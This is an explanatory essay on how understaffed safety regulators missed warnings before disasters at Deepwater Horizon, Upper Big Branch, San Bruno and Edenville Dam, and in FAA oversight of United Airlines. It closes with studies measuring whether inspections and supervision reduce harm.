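The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, quoted in ISHN's *Another oil spill disaster likely without reforms says commission*, concluded that MMS's budget for leasing, environmental protection and regulatory oversight had fallen or stayed roughly static over 20 years while deepwater drilling expanded dramatically. *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), by the Interior Department's Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board, cites a management consultant who told MMS in 2007 that offshore leasing had risen by 200% since 1982 and oil production by 185%, while the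 agency's staffing had fallen by 36% since 1983. Since the number of inspectors stayed about the same, most of the staffing cuts must have fallen on other employees.

In February 2010 MMS asked for $900,000 to hire six more inspectors, or $150,000 each. Two years earlier it had sold drilling leases for $3.7 billion in a single auction, in which BP paid $34 million for the block where it would drill the Macondo well. At $150,000 each, BP's bid would have paid for about 225 inspectors for a year. But lease income did not automatically pay for inspections, and Congress decided each year how much the agency could spend.

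### What an inspector could find with the checklist

Gulf inspectors worked from a national list of "potential incidents of noncompliance", which had 827 entries in 2010. Most were specific checks of equipment or records, such as whether a safety valve closed at the right pressure or whether the operator had kept a test report. For a failed item, the inspector could issue a warning or order the company to shut down the component or the whole facility. Inspectors most often cited a general entry for equipment in unsafe condition, which they used 1,807 times over five years.

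A list of this kind tells a new inspector what to look at and makes it harder for a company to argue that a citation is arbitrary, but this one had not kept up with the technology. The form for drilling inspections had no space for the results of safety-device tests, so inspectors wrote them under "Remarks". A production inspection could also involve reading up to 34 company reports, which inspectors often did during their limited time offshore.

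Inspectors saw dangerous work only if it was under way when they arrived, because operators did not have to tell MMS when they planned a critical operation. Some companies stopped work until the inspector had left. A blowout preventer is the assembly of valves on top of a well that is supposed to seal it in an emergency. Testing one could take more than a day, longer than a typical visit. Helicopter schedules made this worse. In one district, production inspections got priority for flights over drilling inspections, although drilling had changed most.

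New inspectors learned mainly by accompanying experienced ones, for two months to two and a half years, before they could work alone. Only 39% of the inspectors who answered the inspector general's survey thought they had enough training to do the job effectively, and some relied on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting. Inspectors of oil wells on federal land, who worked for another agency in the same department, had to pass an exam after a training programme that could take more than a year. An MMS inspector who had taken that programme reported learning more in that year than in nine years with MMS.

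Unannounced visits were also rare in the Gulf. They made up less than 3% of inspections there in fiscal year 2009, compared with 92% on the Pacific coast, where five inspectors covered 23 facilities. The Gulf office was not making routine unannounced visits in fiscal year 1983 either, according to GAO, even though MMS then inspected 96% of production facilities nationally. More inspectors alone would not have removed the obstacles to such visits. The reasons GAO recorded for the regions without them included reliance on company transport and the need for company staff to shut down equipment for the tests. By 2009, Coast Guard security rules also required 24 hours' notice at some facilities.

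Citation rates also varied by office. In 2009, 38% of inspections by the Lake Jackson office led to at least one citation, compared with 15% at Lake Charles. As with Feinstein's reactor inspectors, the gap could mean that Lake Jackson's platforms were worse, or that its inspectors noticed more violations or were stricter about which ones to cite. There is some evidence that strictness varied, since inspectors told investigators that companies put more pressure on those who issued many citations, and that managers did not always support them.

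Even a well-founded citation might not have cost a company much. The maximum fine was $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators spent $500,000 to $1 million a day to run a facility. MMS issued 2,298 citations in 2009 and referred 87 of them for possible fines. It collected $919,000 in fines that year, or about $400 per citation. Inspectors did have one strong sanction, an order to shut down production, which could cost a company far more. But the fines would have been a weak deterrent even with twice as many inspectors.

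### Macondo's design, cement and tests

Transocean's rig Deepwater Horizon was drilling the Macondo well for BP in about 5,000 feet of water. To finish a well safely, the crew lowers steel pipe, called casing, into the hole and pumps cement around it to keep out the oil and gas under high pressure in the rock. They then check whether the cement is holding with a negative-pressure test, in which they reduce the pressure inside the well and watch whether anything flows in. On 20 April 2010 the crew misread the test and concluded that the cement was holding. Gas reached the rig and exploded, 11 workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped.

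MMS had no rule requiring a negative-pressure test or specifying how to run one, and no detailed requirements for testing cement. The commission's account of the agency's failures, reposted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), includes both gaps. An inspector on the rig that day with the full checklist would have had no item under which to cite a badly run test. A better-trained inspector might have recognised the danger and told someone, but the agency did not ask its inspectors to look for it.

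MMS had more chance to influence the well through permits. It approved BP's drilling permit in May 2009 and several revisions over the following year. On 15 April 2010, five days before the explosion, it approved BP's request to use a single string of casing. The House Energy and Commerce Committee said this design left fewer barriers to the flow of gas but potentially saved BP time and money, and counted it among five BP decisions that may have made a blowout more likely. BP also used only six centralisers, the devices that keep the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it, and skipped a test that could have shown how well the cement had bonded.

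The permit offices were overloaded, and the worst shortage that investigators documented was in handling requests to modify wells already in production. In the New Orleans district, these requests rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, largely because hurricanes had damaged wells and made companies want to plug others before the next storm. By 2010 the office was receiving about ten more requests each week than it could process, and the backlog had reached 400. The engineer responsible worked extra hours every day and at weekends, and could not take leave or attend training.

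Engineers also took turns answering 15 to 20 after-hours calls a week from companies that wanted immediate approval for a change. They could not open the permit database from home, so they wrote down what the caller told them and made what one of them called an educated guess. Some companies phoned one district after another until someone agreed, which the staff called "engineer shopping".

The inspector general found no evidence that the workload had led to an improper approval, but did find that some approvals were poorly justified. Of 3,370 drilling permits approved in the Gulf since 2005, 675 included at least one "departure", or permission to deviate from the regulations. Several departures let companies test the blowout preventer's cutting blades every 14 days instead of every seven. Companies often left out the required justification, so nobody could tell afterwards whether the alternative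 was as safe. Fatigue may explain some of this, but the agency had no standard procedure for reviewing departures, and an engineer with plenty of time might have followed the same local custom.

### Warnings that reached the agency

Macondo's blowout preventer was supposed to stop a blowout with a blind shear ram, a pair of steel blades that cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. MMS had received several reports about the device's weaknesses. A July 2001 report recommended that every deepwater blowout preventer have two sets of these blades, in case one failed. Another in December 2002 gave a "grim picture" of their chance of success, and a third in September 2004 found that critical factors determining whether the blades could cut the pipe had not been considered for some rigs. A separate report in March 2003 raised doubts about the backup systems for closing the preventer.

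MMS wrote a new drilling rule in 2003 that did not require a second set of blades for cutting drill pipe. It did ask companies to show in their permit applications that the blades could cut the pipe they were using. Frank Patton, the drilling engineer for the New Orleans district, later testified that he had never been told to look for this information. The rule therefore asked companies for evidence without ensuring that MMS checked it. Hiring another engineer would not have fixed this unless someone had also told both engineers to read that part of the application.

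Regulation of cementing followed a similar path. In 2000 MMS questioned whether to keep letting companies choose their own cementing methods, since many producing wells had casing pressure problems. An association of 70 offshore companies opposed prescriptive rules. The final rule, issued in 2003, set no prescriptive requirements, and MMS said it would wait for the industry's own committee to finish its guidelines.

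These decisions are hard to blame on a shortage of inspectors. MMS had the reports, considered the question and chose the less demanding option, under an administration that had ordered agencies to speed up energy projects. Regulatory capture would explain this, and so would a sincere belief that the companies understood deepwater wells better than the government did. The two are hard to tell apart when the regulator lacks its own experts, because it then depends on the industry for arguments as well as information. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reports that, during the attempts to stop the spill, one federal employee estimated that the industry had ten times the expertise MMS could bring to the problem. That estimate concerned containing a runaway well, a narrower subject than safe drilling, but interviews with Interior staff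 also showed that higher industry pay made it hard for MMS to recruit the best people.

The lack of earlier disasters in the Gulf also influenced what MMS looked for. In its environmental review for the lease sale, MMS estimated that a large spill would most likely be 4,600 barrels, about a thousandth of what escaped from Macondo. From 2003 it exempted most companies in the Gulf from describing a possible blowout at their wells, so a reviewer would have found BP's plan for Macondo complete even though it contained no such description.

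The commission, usually called the Oil Spill Commission, ranked the companies' management first among the causes of the blowout. Its report, *Deep Water* (2011), identified specific mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the cement contractor, and also found government oversight inadequate. That ranking seems right, because BP knew its own well and had the staff to assess the risk, while MMS saw the well only through applications and occasional visits. A stronger regulator could have made some of those mistakes less likely, chiefly by requiring the test and a second look at the cement.

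### Breaking up the agency

The Interior Department abolished MMS in June 2010 and split its work among a new leasing bureau, a separate revenue office, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which became responsible for inspections and safety rules. BSEE hired more inspectors over the next few years. The Oil Spill Commission had wanted a more independent regulator. It recommended a safety agency within the department headed by a technical expert, and rules at least as strict as those of Norway and Britain, as reported in ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

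New rules in October 2010 required negative-pressure tests on deepwater wells and required a professional engineer to certify the casing and cement design. The department also made operators adopt a safety management system, under which they have to analyse hazards and assess changes to equipment, procedures and staff. It had proposed this rule in June 2009, but the same industry association and the American Petroleum Institute opposed it. The rule brought American regulation closer to the safety case, although companies don't need the regulator to accept their system before they start work. The department didn't issue a requirement for a second set of shear rams until 2016, 15 years after the report that recommended it.

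More demanding reviews took more hours, and the agency already had a backlog. The moratorium on deepwater drilling ended on 13 October 2010, but MMS's immediate successor issued no new deepwater permits until a federal judge ordered it to act on five applications. Before the disaster, drilling permits had usually taken about two weeks. The House Oversight Committee's *BP Oil Spill Recovery Effort* (2012), a report by the committee's Republican staff, uses the industry's term for the delay, "permitorium", and blames inaction. Reluctance may explain some of the delay, but the New Orleans engineers had told investigators that closer scrutiny after the explosion was lengthening a queue they already could not clear.

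The reorganisation separated rig inspectors from the people who sold leases, but it did not change who set the budget or what voters wanted from offshore oil. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan argues that the government could still respond to political pressure, and that attention did return to cheaper energy and higher oil and gas revenue as concern about the spill faded.

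## What warning signs did understaffed regulators of mines, pipelines, dams and airlines miss?

MMS inspectors in the Gulf had no checklist item for the badly run test at Macondo. Fifteen days before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, on 5 April 2010, 29 miners died at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Inspectors there had a rule, a sampling method and a laboratory for the hazard that killed them, and results from the inspectors' own samples had been getting worse for five years. In September 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, after state auditors had failed to notice how little its owner knew about the pipeline. Edenville Dam in Michigan collapsed in 2020, less than two years after it passed from a federal regulator to a much smaller state one. Auditors have since found staff shortages in the federal office that oversees maintenance at United Airlines, though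 nobody has attributed an accident to the shortages.

### Coal dust at Upper Big Branch

Massey Energy ran the mine through a subsidiary. The mine's longwall shearer, a machine that cuts coal as it moves back and forth along a long face, had worn bits and missing water sprays that day, and it ignited some methane. The small explosion that followed threw coal dust into the air, and the burning dust carried the explosion through the northern part of the mine.

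Mines spread rock dust, usually powdered limestone, over coal dust so that the mixture won't burn. Federal rules then required at least 65% of the mixed dust to be incombustible in most tunnels, and at least 80% in tunnels that carry used air away from the working areas. Nobody can judge these percentages reliably by eye, so inspectors collect samples and send them to a laboratory.

MSHA had lost more than half of its coal enforcement staff over the previous decades. The number fell from 1,226 in 1982 to 584 in 2005, according to MSHA (2012), the agency's internal review of its own work at the mine. Three mine disasters in 2006 led Congress to pay for a wave of hiring. District 4, the office for southern West Virginia, had more inspectors by 2010 than in 2005, but they were far less experienced:

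| District 4 | 2005 | March 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Mines to inspect | 406 | 431 |
| Qualified inspectors and specialists | 85 | 127 |
| Mines per qualified person | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Average experience since qualifying | 12.3 years | 5.2 years |

The staff's combined experience (headcount multiplied by average experience) fell by more than a third, from about 1,050 years in 2005 to about 660 in 2010. Fully training an inspector takes about two years, and so few veterans were left that recently qualified inspectors were teaching the newcomers. The people who led the regular inspections at Upper Big Branch had worked for MSHA for 13 to 52 months, including their training.

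District 4 staff still spent 2,682 hours at the mine in the 18 months before the explosion, or about 34 hours a week, and cited 684 violations. In fiscal year 2009 the mine received more citations and orders for "unwarrantable failure" (conduct worse than ordinary negligence) than any other mine in the country.

The law requires MSHA to inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year, but all six regular inspections in those 18 months were incomplete. Inspectors missed one 1.5-mile air tunnel twice in a row. The last inspection, which ended three business days before the disaster, missed only a few isolated areas, but the explosion passed through some of them. Trainees also inspected parts of the mine alone on about 2% of inspection days, which MSHA policy forbade. The inspection notes showed this, but the supervisors responsible for reviewing them did not know about it.

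The reviewers then plotted five years of rock-dust surveys on a map of the mine. Inspectors had surveyed about 64% of the tunnels dug since October 2004. In those areas, they had recorded 599 of 921 valid sampling points as too wet to sample and collected dust from the other 322, or 35%. MSHA therefore had valid samples from about 22% of the new tunnels (35% of 64%).

Wet dust doesn't spread an explosion, so inspectors can reasonably skip a wet spot if someone returns once it has dried. The handbook told inspectors to go back, but at Upper Big Branch nobody had. After the explosion, MSHA checked 422 of the "too wet" points and found 355 dry enough to sample, and 46% of those samples broke the rule. Across District 4, inspectors recorded 67% of sampling points as too wet in fiscal years 2008 and 2009, compared with 27% in other coal districts. Geology may explain part of the gap, since new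 tunnels at Upper Big Branch generally sloped downward and collected water.

The sampling was patchy, but it detected the problem, as even a small sample usually will when a fault is widespread. The share of survey samples that met the standard fell from 90% in fiscal year 2005 to 39% in the six months before the explosion, while compliance rose nationally.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) missed the warning after the laboratory reported its results. The laboratory emailed them to inspectors and their supervisors, and inspectors issued a citation for each of the 17 failed surveys. But they dealt with each failure separately, and MSHA had no report that alerted managers to a mine whose results were getting worse. Inspectors rated the company's negligence as low or moderate in the last eight citations, for which it was fined a total of about $13,000.

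The mine's own record books contained the same warning. In the four months before the explosion, company examiners wrote hundreds of times that conveyor belts needed cleaning or rock dusting, with no sign that anyone had done the work. MSHA inspected the belts 25 times in those months. Examiners had recorded such a hazard just before the shift on 19 of those occasions, and inspectors cited it on six of those 19.

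MSHA lost track of an older warning because of staff turnover. In 2004, after methane had poured out of cracks in the mine floor, MSHA's engineers recommended ways to reduce the danger from future outbursts. District 4 had six managers between June 2003 and 2006, and it never made the company add any of these measures to its ventilation plan. When the company submitted a new plan in 2009, the people who remembered the outburst had left, and the files the plan's reviewers used didn't include the engineers' reports.

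A lack of resources explains some of District 4's failures. The district put the legally required inspections first, so it used specialists in ventilation, roof control and electricity for routine inspections. Because it was short of staff, it skipped six investigations into whether mine managers had knowingly broken the rules. All nine inspectors due for refresher training missed it because the district could not have finished its inspections without them. Part of the course covered MSHA's mistakes before the 2006 disasters, and the reviewers found several of the same mistakes in District 4.

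A bigger budget would not have prevented other failures. Coal inspectors had more than 4,500 pages of instructions, which required them to judge rock dust in older parts of the mine by eye. Some inspectors still followed sampling procedures that MSHA had replaced in 2008, because they had learned the job from colleagues who also used them. A programming error also kept the mine off a list of mines that might face tougher sanctions for a pattern of violations.

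Massey also made inspection harder. It warned foremen underground when inspectors arrived, recorded hazards in production reports instead of the official books, and intimidated miners who might have spoken up. Heyes described the same behaviour in polluting firms. As a result, inspectors found less than they should have during some of those 34 hours a week.

The internal review found no evidence that District 4's conduct caused the explosion. It noted that the faults that ignited the methane, worn bits and missing sprays, arose after the shearer's last inspection on 23 March, so inspectors could not have seen them. The U.S. Department of Labor's summary of the review listed lack of resources first among the reasons for the district's shortcomings. The Independent Assessment Panel's *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012), which the labor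 secretary had requested, concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. The dust evidence supports the panel, because inspectors had years of results showing that the mine was losing its protection against a coal dust explosion.

### Pipeline records at San Bruno

On the evening of 9 September 2010, a 30-inch Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) gas pipeline burst under a residential street, and eight people died in the fire. The rupture threw out a 28-foot length of pipe and left a crater 72 feet long, according to *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents.

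The pipe that burst had been in the ground since 1956. Whoever made it had joined several short pieces and welded some of the lengthwise seams only part of the way through. PG&E's records described it as seamless pipe, which has no lengthwise weld. No qualified American mill made seamless pipe that wide in the 1950s, so an engineer who knew the history of pipe manufacture could have spotted the error without digging up the pipe.

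The California Public Utilities Commission, which also sets the prices gas companies may charge, was responsible for inspecting PG&E's pipelines. It had a small safety staff for thousands of miles of pipe, and relied largely on audits of the company's integrity management programme. Under such a programme, the operator gathers what it knows about each stretch of pipe, works out what could make it fail and chooses how to check for that threat.

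An error in the records can go unnoticed through all of these steps. If the record wrongly lists a pipe as seamless, the company has no apparent reason to check for seam defects and can choose an inspection method that looks for corrosion. An auditor who checks whether the method suits the recorded pipe will find that it does. To find the mistake, the auditor has to question the record itself, which takes more time and more knowledge of old pipelines than checking whether the paperwork is consistent.

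In comments to the commission in July 2011, the City and County of San Francisco (2011) argued that staffing levels had hampered pipeline inspections and audits, and had kept the commission from claiming the maximum federal money available for pipeline safety. If so, the shortage was partly reducing the money available to fix it. The city also blamed the federal pipeline regulator for making it harder to train state inspectors. Apart from staff numbers, it argued that the audits themselves showed a lack of understanding of PG&E's ageing network. San Francisco was a party to the case and had its own interests.

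The federal regulator had not noticed the California commission's problems. It had rated the commission "superior" before the explosion, as an NTSB official pointed out at the hearing covered in the Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion*. Board members said they were dismayed that regulators had lost resources over the years and that inspectors increasingly had to rely on what utilities said about themselves.

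However, the NTSB did not list staffing in its formal statement of causes. It put the main blame on PG&E, for poor quality control in 1956 and inadequate integrity management since. It also found that regulators had contributed in two ways. The commission failed to detect that PG&E's programme was inadequate, and the state and federal governments both exempted existing pipelines when they introduced pressure testing for new ones. In a pressure test, the operator usually fills the pipe with water at well above its normal pressure to see whether it holds. The NTSB thought that such a test would probably have revealed the bad welds.

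The exemption, like the missing rules on well tests at Macondo, is hard to blame on a shortage of inspectors. A shortage is a more plausible cause of the failed audits, but extra staff would have helped only if some of them had known enough to question the records and had time to compare them with the pipe.

### Edenville Dam changes regulators

Boyce Hydro owned four 1920s dams on and around Michigan's Tittabawassee River, including Edenville. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses most private hydroelectric dams, had argued with Edenville's owners for years about its spillways, the gated channels that let floodwater past a dam. The spillways were too small for the flood that federal rules required the dam to survive. Boyce did not enlarge them, and FERC revoked Edenville's licence in September 2018.

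Revoking the licence stopped Boyce from generating electricity, but the lake and the dam remained. Responsibility for safety passed to the state's environment department. Its dam safety unit had a supervisor and two engineers for more than 1,000 dams. At 1,800 paid hours a year each, the two engineers had about three and a half hours a year for all their work on each dam, including site visits, permits and reviews. A state engineer inspected Edenville in October 2018 and judged the dam's structure to be in fair condition.

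On 19 May 2020, after heavy rain had raised the lake, a section of the earth embankment gave way. The water surged downstream, flowed over Sanford Dam and destroyed it too. About 10,000 people had to leave their homes, but nobody died.

The Edenville embankment failed by static liquefaction, in which loose, waterlogged sand suddenly loses its strength without an earthquake. The lake had not overtopped the dam, as everyone who worried about the spillways had feared it might. Landers (2022) reports that investigators traced the failure to improper construction, and that a comprehensive review of the embankment would probably have prevented it. A short visit could not have revealed the weakness, which had been there for more than 90 years. Finding it required comparing how the builders placed the sand with what the design required, then calculating whether the slope would hold with the lake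 unusually high.

Michigan had less than two years to review the embankment. FERC had regulated the dam for decades and had far more engineers, so the small size of the state unit can't explain most of the missed opportunities. More state staff would have given the embankment another chance of a proper review after 2018, but only if they had not spent their time on the spillways, the known problem.

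The Independent Forensic Team's *Failure of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (2022) is the fullest account of what went wrong. Although FERC engaged the team's five members, they concluded with hindsight that it should not have revoked the licence, according to Bridge Michigan. They thought FERC should have worked with the owner, Boyce, and a group representing lakeside property owners on a plan to fix the spillways. Revocation was FERC's strongest sanction against an owner who would not pay for repairs, but it reduced the owner's income and left oversight to a regulator with fewer people.

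The investigators also considered a further release of water that was not possible during the flood. It would have left the lake up to 0.8 feet lower when the dam failed, which they said "may or may not" have prevented the failure. They attributed responsibility to the dam's builders, its owners and both regulators.

Michigan's governor had asked for a separate investigation of the dam's condition, the owner's compliance and the transfer between regulators, along with advice on budgets and law. The first report came from EGLE, the state department that had taken over regulating the dam, so the department was partly judging itself. The legislature later gave it enough money to double the staff of its dam safety unit, and set aside $41 million for grants and loans. The grants and loans may matter as much as the extra staff, because finding a dangerous dam does little good if its owner can't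 afford to repair it.

### Virtual inspections at United Airlines

Several in-flight incidents, including engine failures and emergency landings, prompted the Transportation Department's inspector general to begin an audit in 2024 of how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees maintenance at United Airlines. The report, dated 18 February 2026, found that the FAA had too few inspectors, too little travel money and poor workforce planning. In July 2025, 33% of the authorised posts in the FAA office responsible for United were vacant, according to the travel blog Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2026).

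The shortage was worst in some specialities. The FAA had two inspectors to oversee United's engine operation, which handles more than 2,000 engines, and one of them was due to retire in 2026, according to an article reposted by the International Federation of Airworthiness. AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices* reports that the lack of inspectors had increased workloads, which was contributing to high turnover.

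FAA policy required the office overseeing United Airlines' maintenance to postpone an inspection if it lacked the resources to visit. Newsday reports that managers instead told inspectors to do it virtually. AltexSoft's *Federal Audit Says FAA Short on Inspectors for United Maintenance Checks* reports that 109 of the office's 273 inspections in 2024, or 40%, were virtual.

An inspector at a desk can read a maintenance log almost as well as one in a hangar, but it is much harder to watch a mechanic fit a part or notice the wrong tools on the bench. The inspector general reviewed 33 reports of virtual inspections and found that in nearly half of them, inspectors had marked at least 50% of the questions "not observable". If those reports are typical, almost one in five of the office's inspections in 2024 left half or more of their questions unanswered. If a fault is equally likely to fall under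 any of the questions, an inspection that answers only half of them has at most a 50% chance of finding it.

The wording on the inspection form also matters. If an office postpones an inspection for "resources not available", its records show the missed visit and the reason, but if an inspector completes it virtually and marks the difficult questions "not observable", the records show a finished inspection. According to AirlineGeeks, the FAA did not properly account for its under-resourced inspections when it assessed the airline's risk. An office that uses past inspections to choose its next ones could therefore treat an unexamined area as one with no known problems.

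The FAA replied that it had inspected virtually to maintain "surveillance continuity and risk-based oversight" when resources were short. A partial check on time may be better than a full one a year late, but the office could have done the virtual check and still listed the site visit as overdue. The FAA accepted most of the recommendations and planned changes through 2026. United declined to comment to Reuters, according to Shepardson.

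More money would fix only some of the problems the auditors found. Inspectors also struggled to get the airline's data. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) notes that the FAA had not carried out every recommendation made since 2019 for improving its reviews of airlines' safety systems and data. Earlier audits had also criticised the FAA's oversight of other airlines.

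The lack of an accident is weak evidence that the gaps in the FAA's oversight are harmless. United's own mechanics and inspectors check its aircraft first, and fatal airline accidents are so rare that the FAA could become much less likely to detect faults without any visible result for years. The audit findings are equally weak evidence of danger, because the auditors showed that the FAA was not inspecting properly, but not that it had missed a serious fault.

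### The four cases compared

All four regulators had an official record that made their oversight look better than it was. District 4 had a citation on record for every failed dust survey, and California's commission had a "superior" rating. Michigan had a recent inspection of Edenville on file, and the FAA's office had a list of completed inspections.

| Case | Staff and workload | Warning sign | Where it was lost | Official view of resources |
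|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Big Branch | 127 qualified staff for 431 mines, with 5.2 years' average experience | Dust samples meeting the standard fell from 90% to 39% | Inspectors cited each failure, but nobody followed the trend | A major cause, alongside poor training, supervision and instructions |
| San Bruno | A small state staff for thousands of miles of pipeline | Records listed a type of pipe that mills did not make | Auditors accepted the company's records | Board members criticised cuts, but the formal causes omit staffing |
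| Edenville | Three people for more than 1,000 dams | Loose sand in the embankment | Nobody reviewed the whole embankment, before or after the transfer | One weakness among many, shared by builders, owners and two regulators |
| United | A third of posts vacant, and two inspectors for over 2,000 engines | Inspection reports with half the questions unanswered | The office counted them as completed inspections | Staff, travel money and planning all insufficient |

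## Do fewer inspectors cause more harm, or is something else to blame?

Piper Alpha, Macondo, Upper Big Branch, San Bruno and Edenville all failed under understaffed regulators. But investigators only write reports about places where something went wrong. If four in five regulators are understaffed, about four in five disasters will happen under an understaffed regulator even if staffing makes no difference. To measure the effect of staffing, we would also need to know how many understaffed regulators had no disaster in the same years, and how many well-staffed regulators had one.

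Comparing all the sites a regulator oversees would bring in those missing cases. Unfortunately, inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, counted the fires, spills, injuries and other incidents on oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico in the year after an inspection:

| Inspectors on the visit | Inspections | Share followed by an incident within 12 months |
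|---|---|---|
| One | 1,396 | 7.5% |
| Two | 509 | 8.8% |
| Three | 89 | 14.6% |
| Four or more | 14 | 28.6% |

It's very unlikely that the extra inspectors caused the incidents. The agency probably sent larger teams to platforms it already considered risky, or to larger platforms, where more can go wrong. This problem, in which greater danger leads an agency to send more inspectors, is called reverse causation.

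Other errors can make inspections look better than they are. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Levine (2012) points out that a workplace's injury rate usually falls back after a sudden rise. If an inspector comes because of a serious accident, injuries will probably fall afterwards even if the inspection achieves nothing. Injury records can also make inspections look worse than they are, because inspectors make companies record injuries more fully. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

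Researchers have therefore looked for inspections, or losses of inspectors, that happened for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the sites were.

### Workplaces picked by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in the *Science* paper behind Levine's testimony, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that Cal/OSHA could have picked but didn't. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because an inspection doesn't give a company a new reason to file them.

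Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs), so the true effect could be small. The researchers found some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or drove firms out of business.

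The study was less random than its title suggests. The researchers did not know which workplaces had been eligible for random selection but not selected, so they chose comparison firms by matching on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces to visit. The Department of Labor rated the causal evidence "moderate" for these reasons, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

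The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery. OSHA listed workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate and, for many of them, drew lots to decide which to inspect that year. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports that among 13,251 workplaces, being chosen reduced serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) by 3% over the inspection year and the next three. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, so each inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4%, or 0.8 injuries. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time.

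Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection (9%) over five years. The longer period probably explains part of the difference. The earlier figure also understated the effect, because 24% of the workplaces that were not drawn for inspection were inspected within the next three years anyway, which made the two groups more alike. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 on average, so the agency spent between about $1,400 and $4,300 per serious injury prevented, depending on the estimate.

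OSHA's plan for 2027 includes about 12,700 fewer inspections than it did in 2024. If each inspection prevents 0.8 to 2.4 serious injuries, the cut would lead to roughly 10,000 to 30,000 more over the following four or five years. That range may well be too high, because the workplaces in the lottery were unusually dangerous. But when OSHA is short-staffed, it first cuts programmed inspections, the kind the researchers studied. They also measured only injuries at the inspected workplaces, so their figures leave out injuries prevented at other companies that fixed their machines because they feared a visit.

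Levine lists three studies, published between 1979 and 1991, that found no effect. None of them used random selection or another way to make sure that the inspected workplaces resembled the rest.

### Two supervisors for almost 500 savings banks

The lotteries show how one visit affects one workplace. It's much harder to measure what happens when a whole industry loses most of its inspectors, because governments don't dismiss inspectors at random and disasters at reactors or dams are too rare for statistical analysis. Banks are a useful substitute because enough of them fail to analyze statistically, and their regular financial reports let researchers see them taking more risk years before any collapse.

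In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) studied savings and loan associations, or thrifts, American savings banks that lent mostly to home buyers. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks each supervised the thrifts in their own district. The one for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983. The official reason was that Dallas had better transport links. Arkansas's members of Congress also no longer had the influence to stop the move. The bank moved within months and gave its staff little help to relocate.

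In the supervision division, 37 of the 48 employees resigned. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they shared almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum. Supervisors judged the quality of a thrift's loans and pressed its directors to change course. The district also had federal examiners, who checked the accounts against the rules. Fewer examiners left, but examinations per thrift still fell by 28%, and most of the examinations still carried out took part of a day instead of several days. Kandrac and Schlusche also show that 43% of the district's examiners were trainees in 1984, compared with 22% in all districts.

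To estimate the effect, they compared the change in the Dallas district with the change elsewhere:

effect = (after − before, Dallas district) − (after − before, other districts)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all thrifts equally, such as interest rates. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the move. Their risky lending had followed parallel trends in the year before the move.

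After the move, the share of assets in risky property lending rose by an average of about 3.5 percentage points more in the Dallas district than elsewhere. By the end of 1985 the gap exceeded seven points. Thrifts in the district also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose slightly, but only because they relied more on accounting items such as goodwill. Without those items it fell by about 1% of assets. At the start of 1986 the other districts promised 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive checks, and the extra risk-taking stopped when they arrived.

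The local economy does not seem to explain the extra risk-taking, although Texas and Louisiana depended on oil and its price was falling. Kandrac and Schlusche tested this in several ways. Similar commercial banks in the same district had a different supervisor and did not take more risk. Thrifts in Arkansas, which had little oil, took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Leaving out Texas hardly changed the results.

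They estimate that the loss of supervision led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the government's deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. These estimates are less certain than the lending results, because they calculated them from the link between risky lending and failure in other districts. The regulator also closed failing thrifts later. Those that failed in the Dallas district were about three times as likely as others to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year earlier.

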